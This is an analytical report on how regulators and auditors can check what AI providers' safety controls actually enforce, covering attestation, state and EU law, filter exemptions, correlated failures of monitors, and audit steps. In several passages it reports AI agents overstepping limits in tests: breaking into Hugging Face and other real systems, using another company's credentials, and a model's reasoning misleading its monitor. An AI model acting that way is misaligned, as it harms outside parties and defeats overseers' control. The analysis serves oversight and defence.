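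The verification caught all 210 simulated attacks, in which the researchers changed the filter's code, the attestation or the answer. The system made responses about 34% slower on average. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

A valid proof is evidence that the filter checked a particular answer, but Llama Guard 3, one of the filters tested, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples. An unsafe answer could therefore easily come with a valid proof. A dishonest developer could also practise getting past the filter, since its code is public.

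In the experiment, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the TEE attested the code that called the filter but not the service's computation. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services, and warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

### Proof of which model answered

A customer may also suspect that a provider has quietly substituted a cheaper model. Some cryptographic methods can prove that an answer came from a given model without revealing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, but they are slow. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that the most efficient full proof system its researchers knew of took about 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to process the prompt. The proofs also cover a simplified version of the model's arithmetic, so an honest provider running the normal version may be unable to produce one.

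Methods that need less computation record a tag that depends on the model's internal calculations. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi et al., 2026) reports that its method added 0.97% to the provider's computing time for LLaMA 2. Such a small increase makes computing time a weaker excuse for refusing to provide proof, but the provider still has to agree to take part.

Customers can do one kind of check alone, using a statistical test that compares a service's answers with those from a reference copy of the model. In *From Models to Services* (2026), the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the changes that researchers had made, with an average of ten samples per prompt. Customers have no reference copy of a closed model such as Claude, so they can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. This may reveal that something has changed, but not whether the original model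 was the promised one.

Customers of the major AI platforms mostly cannot get hardware proof of what is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon Bedrock lets customers run its hosted models in a trusted execution environment (TEE) through the normal interface, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document a way to do so. The hardware exists, and the paper estimates that providers could adapt it within two to three years if a regulator required it.

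### Signed receipts

A *workload receipt* is a signed record of a computing job. It might state which model ran, when, and on how much text. An auditor could collect receipts without reading the prompts. But if the provider signs them, each receipt is what *FlashProve-Next* calls "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". A receipt would still have some value, because a provider that signed a false one could not later deny having made the claim.

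*AEX* (2026) attests where an AI service's response came from and works with existing services. By design, it does not attempt to prove which code or model ran.

A more ambitious proposal would remove the provider's control over the signature. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. All traffic to and from the chip would pass through this processor, which could sign claims about the chip's work and combine them across many chips without revealing the details. The device would erase its signing key if someone tried to open the case.

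The processor could also enforce rules, such as running a model only with particular safeguards in place. This would cover every job on the chip, including those from customers who did not ask for proof. But the design needs more research, and early versions might have to compromise on security. It would also provide no information about jobs on chips without the extra processor.

### When the operator owns the building

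TEEs are known to be vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the machine. In 2025, several academic teams used such access to break commercial TEEs, including ones based on Intel and AMD processors, and some of the teams could forge attestations. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these products to withstand such attacks.

That is a reasonable answer for a bank that rents a server and mainly fears hackers or a dishonest technician, since locked doors and cameras make physical attacks difficult. It is much less reassuring to a regulator checking whether the platform operator is telling the truth, because the operator owns the doors and cameras and can work on its own machines for as long as it likes.

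Apple's plans for PCC account for skilled attackers with physical access. Apple relies on inspections to make large-scale tampering expensive and likely to be discovered, and on anonymous routing to stop an attacker who has compromised a few servers from choosing whose data to read. These measures would be weaker against Apple itself, which organises the inspections. Extending PCC to Google Cloud may help, because Google controls the building, Apple controls the software and other companies supply some of the chips. Cheating would probably require at least two of these companies to cooperate, or a flaw that one of them could exploit alone.

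### The endpoint without a filter

Even perfect hardware would not cover requests that are handled elsewhere. Suppose an AI platform answers one million requests. Its main endpoint runs a harm filter in a TEE and returns a valid attestation with each of 830,000 answers. A second endpoint, for customers with approved exemptions, handles the other 170,000 requests with the same model but no filter or TEE.

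The provider truthfully tells a regulator that its filter runs on attested hardware, and the regulator could verify all 830,000 attestations without finding an error. But if the regulator concludes that the filter checks every request, it will be wrong about the 17% that go through the second endpoint, which does not appear in any of the attestations.

The same gap matters less for Apple's privacy promise, because iPhone users want the protection and their phones withhold data from a server that cannot prove what it is running. Customers exempt from a misuse filter have asked to avoid it, so their software will accept a server without one. The people whom the filter protects may never send the platform a request, in which case they cannot check what the server is running.

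The regulator therefore needs to know the total number of requests. If the provider billed for one million, the regulator could see that 170,000 attestations were missing, unless the provider bills separately for the second endpoint or does not charge for its own staff's use. Receipts from every chip would be harder to evade, but only if the regulator also had a complete list of the chips. The provider could make the check easier by running the second endpoint in a TEE as well and publishing the measurement of its software. The regulator could then use that endpoint's attestations to count the answers that had not gone through the filter.

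## Laws that hold AI developers to their published safety claims

Few providers voluntarily disclose how many requests bypassed their filters, so regulators need a legal power to obtain that number. Most new AI safety laws instead rely on documents that developers write about themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and penalises those that fail to follow their own.

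### The duties in SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute. The law covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Those developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outsiders to assess whether its safeguards work, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. SB 53 requires companies to cover these topics but lets them decide their own approach to each. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change within 30 days and justify it. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarises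 its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption does not extend to the duty to comply, so a company that broke its framework could still face a penalty even if it reasonably believed it had complied.

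SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the failures in earlier sections are far smaller. The law would not apply if the insurer's assistant read confidential files or Copilot left gaps in an audit log.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving the developer to get around the developer's monitoring can count even if no harm results, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

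OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without triggering the disclosure rules in California's SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to ask. It told Fortune (2026) that its own improvements had required "substantial engineering work", and a stricter law would require similar work from its competitors.

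Legislators had weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California Assembly lists amendments that limited some types of reportable incident to cases of actual harm, added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and SB 53 gives nobody the power to inspect a developer's systems. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the full versions for five years. The Attorney General may hear from insiders, because SB 53 protects employees who report violations if their job is to manage safety risks. The amendments removed that protection for contractors.

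### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, about a month after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires such models to have extra safeguards against deceptive behaviour, sabotage of safety research and concealment of abilities. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

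OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said it required the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability in OpenAI's tests and that its internal experts agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

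The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

According to its own report on the model, OpenAI applied the "high" cybersecurity category as a precaution. It did not take the same precaution for autonomy, although its measurements there were also inconclusive. In OpenAI's interpretation, this made the extra safeguards unnecessary.

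A court would first have to decide what the framework required. If it required the safeguards, OpenAI broke it, even if the company sincerely read it differently. The good-faith exemption would make the ambiguity a better defence against a charge of misleading statements. If the safety report changed the framework's meaning instead of explaining it, OpenAI would also have had to publish the modified framework with a justification. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule for frameworks.

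The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No official finding on the release appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the dispute has not settled how freely a developer may interpret its own promises. The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies also write the standards they are graded against.

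### What other authorities can inspect

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the Act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement with their identity, contact details and, if they are privately or closely held, their ownership. They share the cost of administering these statements.

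The original RAISE Act bill would have given New York's Attorney General access to unredacted safety plans. In the final version, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives developers' reports instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to write and enforce rules as broad. The department might use that power to demand more evidence, but the duties in the Act itself concern documents.

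Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can examine more than a published framework, but the audit's value will depend on how much access to running systems the developer must give.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 allows it to request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

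With this access, the Commission could send a model harmful prompts and observe the responses. It would still need records to learn how the provider had handled customers' requests the month before, and it could learn nothing about an exempt endpoint by testing the main one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) is voluntary. In December 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

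| Law or agreement | Documents | Running systems |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes: frameworks, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes: similar reports, plus ownership statements | No express duty; future rules could add one |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, including through annual audits from 2028 | Possibly, through the auditor |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on demand | Yes, by evaluating the model |
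| White House Accord | Yes, through outside auditors | Depends on the auditors' access |

### False security claims under older laws

Much older consumer protection laws also cover promises about smaller harms. The FTC can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

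In 2020, the FTC accused the video-calling company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could let it access customers' meetings. Zoom settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to regular independent assessments of its security programme. The alleged deception was the difference between the encryption Zoom advertised and the encryption it provided, so the FTC did not need to show that anyone had listened to a meeting.

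CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC has not established that either company deceived anyone. States have similar consumer protection laws. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Florida had sued OpenAI, alleging that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

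False statements to the government can also lead to criminal charges. In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee accused of misleading federal agencies about the security of a cloud platform and its compliance with FedRAMP's requirements. The former employee has pleaded not guilty, according to ProPublica. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which said it had reported the matter to the government.

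The government can also bring civil cases. Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, agreed in 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented the cybersecurity of products sold to federal agencies. The Justice Department maintained that Illumina's claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred.

Each of these cases depends on a specific statement that the government can compare with the facts. FedRAMP's reviewers could not determine whether Microsoft encrypted all of GCC High's data in transit, but such missing evidence does not by itself prove that anyone lied.

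### California and the European Commission turn to the July incidents

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which are older and broader than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

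Other states had raised a similar complaint in August. In a joint letter, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment really was isolated.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The difference alone does not prove deception, since the two totals could reflect different definitions of an incident. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If so, even an authority that can demand documents has had trouble establishing what happened.

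OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, but they could be far higher if it counted every misled customer. No ruling on the allegations appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

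Advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law a few days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not damages. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law may give private groups another way to take developers to court.

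The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents entered outside systems during tests. The Next Web has reported that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to use its inspection powers on the incidents that prompted its interest.

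### Whether penalties encourage vague promises

A developer that promises to stop 99% of jailbreaks takes a legal risk if it stops only 98%. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break, so penalties for breaking promises may encourage companies to make vague ones.

Many frameworks were already vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), with 25% for limited information. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, 34%. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

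One criterion was whether outsiders verify that *deployment measures* (safeguards against misuse, such as filters and usage monitoring) are good enough. Stelling and colleagues found such verification "almost fully absent". OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each, and both left themselves free to decide whether to use outside verification. Anthropic scored 10% for promising to seek outside input. None of the 12 companies committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

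These scores measure companies' written commitments, not their conduct, so a company could score well while ignoring its promises or score badly despite thorough but unpublished tests. The researchers work at SaferAI and disclose that it helped G42 write its framework. They did not score the new version of Anthropic's policy released in February 2026.

The assessment provides some evidence that SB 53 did not cause the vagueness. For example, xAI published specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025, a month before California enacted the law. Companies may have anticipated the penalties, but they also had other reasons to avoid specific commitments. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their scoring method fixed, so scores for frameworks written since January 2026 could show whether companies have become more cautious about what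 they commit to.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the incentive to write vague commitments is still a concern, since unclear wording let OpenAI make an argument it could not have made under a precise rule. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring companies to publish and justify material changes, so the public can see when a company weakens or drops a specific promise. But it does not prevent such changes or require the promises to be specific.

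Dropping the penalties would make it less risky for developers to publish precise promises, but also less risky to break them. Legislators could instead require developers to disclose particular facts. The EU's code of practice partly does this by requiring signatories to submit frameworks that meet specified criteria. California could require each framework to state which requests a safeguard covers and what share are exempt. SB 53 already penalises companies that fail to publish a compliant document, so a developer that wrote only "appropriate coverage" would then risk a penalty for being vague.

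## How exceptions weaken layered safety claims

Developers' published safety claims usually rest on several layers of protection. The table compares twelve cases in which at least one layer did less than people relied on it to do.

| Case | Promised or expected | Configured | Enforced | Length of gap | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | Firewall and encryption protect customers' data | Faulty firewall with access to the files | Outsider copied the files | Unknown; bank learned 117 days after the copying | Outside researcher |
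| Microsoft's AI researchers | Private storage account | Link with full control of the account | Anyone with the link could read and overwrite files | Almost three years | Wiz |
| DeepSeek | Private chats | Database with no password | Anyone online could read chats | Unknown | Wiz |
| Actor tokens | Access rules cover everyone | Rules on for all users and resources | Microsoft's services skipped them, and outsiders could too | Unknown | Outside researcher |
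| Microsoft's stolen key | Consumer key cannot open business email | Key due to retire in March 2021 | Key opened business email in 2023 | At least May to June 2023 | A customer |
| Copilot audit log | Record of every file Copilot reads | Auditing on | Some reads left no record | At least a year | Outside researchers |
| Copilot Studio | Record of listed administrative actions | Logging always on | Four actions left no record | At least two months; partly returned after the fix | Datadog |
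| Copilot and confidential emails | Copilot does not process them | Rule on | Copilot summarised those in two folders | Weeks, possibly months | Customers |
| Israeli military on Azure | No mass surveillance of civilians | Contract terms | Microsoft confirmed parts of the press reports | Unclear; project dates from late 2021 | Journalists |
| Claude hacking tests | No internet access | Connection left open by mistake | Claude entered real systems | First known incident January 2026; tests stopped in July | Anthropic |
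| GCC High | Data encrypted in transit | Incomplete diagrams | Unknown | Unresolved after four years of review | Government reviewers |
| LiteLLM | Certified security | Publishing credentials within reach of an outside tool | Two malicious releases went out | About 40 minutes | Unclear; a crash exposed it |

Outsiders found seven of these twelve gaps and customers found two. Anthropic was the only company that clearly found its own, and it went looking because of OpenAI's disclosure. Outsiders and customers probably find a smaller share of gaps in general, since a company that finds a gap itself can often repair it without telling anyone.

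In the three Copilot cases, an auditor who read only the settings would have found nothing wrong. At Capital One, at DeepSeek and in the Claude tests, the settings were wrong, so the owners could have found the problem by checking them. The gaps also differ in how many layers they removed. Copilot's faulty email rule removed one, while Actor tokens bypassed access rules, logging and revocation.

### The arithmetic of an exception

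*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers for generative AI but "nobody says what a layer is worth". People usually justify layers by multiplying their miss rates. If three independent layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Suppose that a share *q* of harmful requests skips all three layers. The share that gets through is then (1 − *q*) × 0.001 + *q*. With *q* at 1%, this is about 1.1%, eleven times as much as before. The table applies the same reasoning to 100,000 harmful requests.

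| Exception | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1% skip one layer | 109 |
| 1% skip two layers | 199 |
| 1% skip all three | 1,099 |
| 20% skip all three | 20,080 |

An exception to a single layer does little damage here because the other two still catch most of what comes through. But better layers cannot make up for an exemption from all three. A fourth layer that also misses 10% would cut the number getting through from 100 to 10 without exemptions, but only from 1,099 to about 1,010 with the full exemption. Halving the exempt share would help the provider far more than adding another filter.

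How much an exception weakens a layered safety claim depends on the share of *harmful* requests that are exempt, which can be very different from the exempt share of all traffic. Suppose a platform handles a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and 10,000 (1%) are exempt from every layer. If harmful requests are spread evenly, ten of them are exempt and about one more gets past the layers, so about 11 get through. If people with bad intentions have found the exempt route and use it for 200 of the harmful requests, about 201 get through.

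A provider can use billing records to measure its exempt traffic, but it will struggle to count the harmful requests within that traffic, especially if the exemption also switches off the monitoring that would find them. The harmful share can also change quickly, because attackers who learn of the exemption have a strong incentive to use it.

### Layers that fail together

The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently, which they don't in a common-cause failure. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) calls the link that lets a shared cause reach several components a "coupling mechanism".

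The standard way to estimate such failures is the *beta-factor model*, which assumes that a shared cause disables every layer at once. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If each of three layers misses a fraction *m* of harmful requests, the fraction that gets past all three is roughly β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)³. When *m* and β are both 10%, the shared part contributes 1% and the independent part only 0.07%. The total, 1.07%, is almost the same as when 1% of harmful requests skip every layer.

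At worst, shared failures make three layers no better than one. If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests and all three miss the same ones (β = 100%), the system misses 10%. Full exemptions can do more damage because exempt requests skip every layer. If 20% of harmful requests are exempt, the system misses at least 20%, more than any one layer would miss without exemptions.

The international standard for industrial safety equipment, IEC 61508, lists betas of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment, according to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*. AI models that check the same material share far more of their failures. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested several checks on 560 actions that an AI agent should not be allowed to take. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. They both missed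 5.2%, compared with the roughly 1.1% expected if they failed independently. Under the beta-factor formula, that result corresponds to a beta of about 46%.

Yang also tested a set of fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The rules alone missed 13.4% of harmful actions, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their separate miss rates. Adding a different kind of layer therefore helped more than adding a slightly more accurate layer of the same kind. But the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set from areas they were not written for, and Yang did not test attackers who study the rules to evade them. Some of the overlap in the judges' misses may also arise because certain cases are hard for any judge. Yang's estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%.

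During the experiment, the service substituted an older Claude model for the one Yang had requested as a judge in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was a field naming the model that had answered. A provider that measures how well its layers work together needs to check later that the same layers are still running.

Examining models' internal activity does not remove the overlap in their errors either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared models' written verdicts with *probes*, tools that read a model's internal activity. Both written verdicts in a pair accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for pairs of probes. The probes did better because each made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were at least as closely correlated as those in the written verdicts.

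Independent teams of people also make overlapping mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. In a more recent study of code from twelve AI models, combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement expected if their failures had been independent.

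### Shared identity, shared logs and shared evidence

*SAGE* (2026) lists shared training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure as reasons that layers fail together. In the cases above, the layers more often shared an identity system, a log or a piece of text.

A customer's filters, access rules and activity logs, for example, all depend on Entra ID. An average β would describe this dependence poorly. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between redundant parts that happen to fail from the same cause and a single digital system whose failure affects everything connected to it. It recommends modelling the second kind explicitly. For an AI platform, that means drawing the identity system as one component on which the other layers depend, and asking which protections would remain if it failed.

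Shared logs create a less obvious dependency. A company might count automatic alerts, internal investigations and a yearly audit as three layers. If all three rely on the Copilot audit log, they all miss any event the log omits, and the multiplication should count them as one layer for that event.

The same problem arises when one component evaluates another by reading its output. For example, Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning misled the monitor that reviewed its transcript.

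An extra layer can even provide a way in. Anthropic believes a security company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, which is how Mythos 5 obtained that company's credentials. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM also got in through a security scanner. Scanners need access to what they protect, so an attacker who controls a scanner gets that access.

Nuclear engineers can quantify shared failures because they have recorded them for decades. Ma and colleagues report that common-cause failures in a US database fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. It is unclear from the count alone whether plants removed shared causes or had fewer failures of every kind. AI providers publish so few failures of their controls that nobody could calculate a comparable trend, or a reliable β, for a commercial platform.

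Similar doubts apply to the techniques developers use to make the models themselves safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven of these techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. It begins with an example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if the failures were perfectly correlated.

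Dung and Mai found that three techniques that are easy to add to current models share almost all their weaknesses. Two of these train a model on feedback from people or from another AI, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. For example, all three could fail if a model learned to behave well only during training. By contrast, debate between AI systems and direct changes to a model's internal representations have largely different weaknesses, so Dung and Mai suggest research on combining them.

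Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It gives no failure rates, and they rate at least one technique more favourably in their table than in their text. It covers training methods, whereas most of the cases here involve filters, logs and access rules. Still, it offers a useful way to choose a new layer, by first asking what would make the existing ones fail.

### Do vetted customers make exemptions safe?

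Providers grant exemptions selectively, so exempt customers may send fewer harmful requests than others. A hospital or a bank, for example, has a reputation to protect and can face legal action. None of the cases above shows an approved customer abusing an exemption from Azure's filters or from abuse monitoring.

The better the safety layers are, the safer exempt customers need to be. Suppose exempt customers send 17% of a platform's requests and skip every layer, while the layers let through 0.1% of other customers' harmful requests. Exempt customers' requests would have to be harmful about 1/200 as often as other customers' to add no more harmful traffic than the other customers do. If the layers let through 10%, about half as often would be enough. Vetting customers therefore justifies exempting them from weak controls better than from strong ones, although providers are likely to cite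 it for both.

It is hard to test whether exempting customers from staff review is safe. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published how often exempt customers' requests turn out to be harmful. The absence of known abuse is weak evidence of safety when the exemption stops staff from reviewing the requests.

Platforms vet the customer, but an exemption applies to anyone who holds that customer's credentials. Someone who steals an exempt customer's key therefore gets the exemption without being vetted. Mythos 5 entered a security company's database with that company's own credentials, and the Actor token fault let outsiders use an exception that Microsoft had meant for its own services.

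The Claude tests are a harder case for the vetting argument because the harm did not require anyone to be dishonest. It came from a connection that neither Anthropic nor its chosen testing partner knew was open. Checking a customer's intentions does little to prevent this kind of mistake, so a provider also needs to check the environment where an exempt customer will use the model.

### Can other layers compensate?

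In the calculation, exempting 1% of harmful requests from a single layer raised the number that got through only from 100 to 109, which supports the argument that one layer can make up for an exception to another. Copilot's email fault is the best example among the cases, because each user's own permissions still applied when the rule failed.

Even there, the permissions did not replace the failed rule, which was meant to keep Copilot away from emails the user could read. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that layers are complementary because each deals with a different kind of failure. Its example is an AI agent that takes in poisoned data, which a guardrail on the agent's later actions cannot fully neutralise. A provider that exempts customers from a filter should therefore be able to name another layer that catches the same harm and still applies to them.

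Anthropic relied on network isolation to make it safe to test Claude without the classifiers, but the isolation failed. Anthropic has since built a replica of the Mythos 5 test to see how much the models' own training would help. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is an improvement, but training that fails in about 30% of such runs is a poor substitute for working network isolation. The replica was a simulation, so the rates might differ on the real internet.

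Some layers did limit the harm. PyPI quickly removed both Mythos 5's package and the malicious LiteLLM releases, and the State Department's own alert exposed an email theft that Microsoft had missed. Each of these layers was run by a different organisation from the one that made the original mistake, so the mistake had not disabled it.

In the Capital One breach, one stolen set of credentials got the intruder past the permissions and, according to SecAlerts, also allowed the decryption of data. But the bank had replaced some fields with stand-in values, a method called tokenisation. comforte's *6 takeaways from the Capital One data breach*, a security vendor's article that recommends the method, explains that those fields stayed protected because recovering them required a different process.

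That protection was uneven. Nearly all US Social Security numbers stayed safe, but Capital One reports that the breach compromised about one million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. Capital One does not explain the difference in its notice. In January 2021, a year and a half after discovering the breach, the bank found that the stolen files also contained the Social Security numbers of about 4,700 more people.

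## How an auditor or regulator could test what was enforced

Suppose a provider tells its customers that every request to a model passes through an output filter. An auditor can use tests and records to check whether the filter ran on each request. No single step would catch every kind of gap, so the check needs several.

| Step | Gap it would catch |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim with its scope and period | A general promise with unstated limits, like Microsoft's page on default filtering, which did not hold for Claude in preview |
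| 2. List every route to the model | An unfiltered second endpoint, or a neglected interface like the one that exposed Entra ID tenants |
| 3. Compare the register of exceptions with live settings | An undocumented exception, like a contractor's forgotten test account |
| 4. Run negative tests on each route | A software fault behind correct settings, like the Copilot rule that failed in two folders |
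| 5. Compare filter decisions with an independent count | Answers that went out while the filter was down, or by a route nobody listed |
| 6. Examine changes and outages during the period | A control that worked for only part of the period, or broke again after a fix |
| 7. Set conditions under which the finding expires | A sound finding about March that a customer relies on in June, after the provider has changed the filter |

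### Wording, routes and exceptions

The auditor might ask the provider to sign a stricter statement: "From 1 to 31 March, the output filter finished checking every answer from this model before any part of the answer left our systems." The provider may be unable to sign it, because some customers may receive answers word by word while the filter is still checking them. Other customers may have a setting that flags harmful text without blocking it. That would satisfy the statement, but most readers would expect a filter to block the text. The statement should also specify whether it covers free trials, tests and use by the provider's own staff.

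The team that runs the filter knows which routes go through it. To find routes that bypass it, the auditor should check which network addresses accept traffic, which credentials can call the model and which machines hold a copy of it. Developers also keep preview versions for partners, special versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit can be right about the main service and miss a riskier one, a danger that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call "portfolio blindness" in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

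For each exception, the register should give the customer, the control, the approver, the dates and the number of requests. The auditor can compare it with the live settings of every account, since a program can read 100,000 settings almost as easily as 300. An exempt account missing from the register is an obvious problem. A registered exception with no matching setting may be worse because, although the exemption may have ended, it may also be written into the software somewhere the auditor has not looked.

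An auditor would not have found Microsoft's Actor tokens by checking settings, so the auditor also has to ask engineers what skips the filter. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

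### Negative tests that show whether the filter ran

A negative test of an output filter has to make the model produce something the filter should block. But if a filter catches 90% of harmful text, one harmful answer in ten will get through even when the filter runs every time, so a harmful answer getting through doesn't prove that the filter failed to run. The provider and the auditor can avoid this ambiguity by agreeing on a harmless marker phrase that the filter always blocks. If the phrase reaches the auditor, the filter either did not run or did not block what it flagged.

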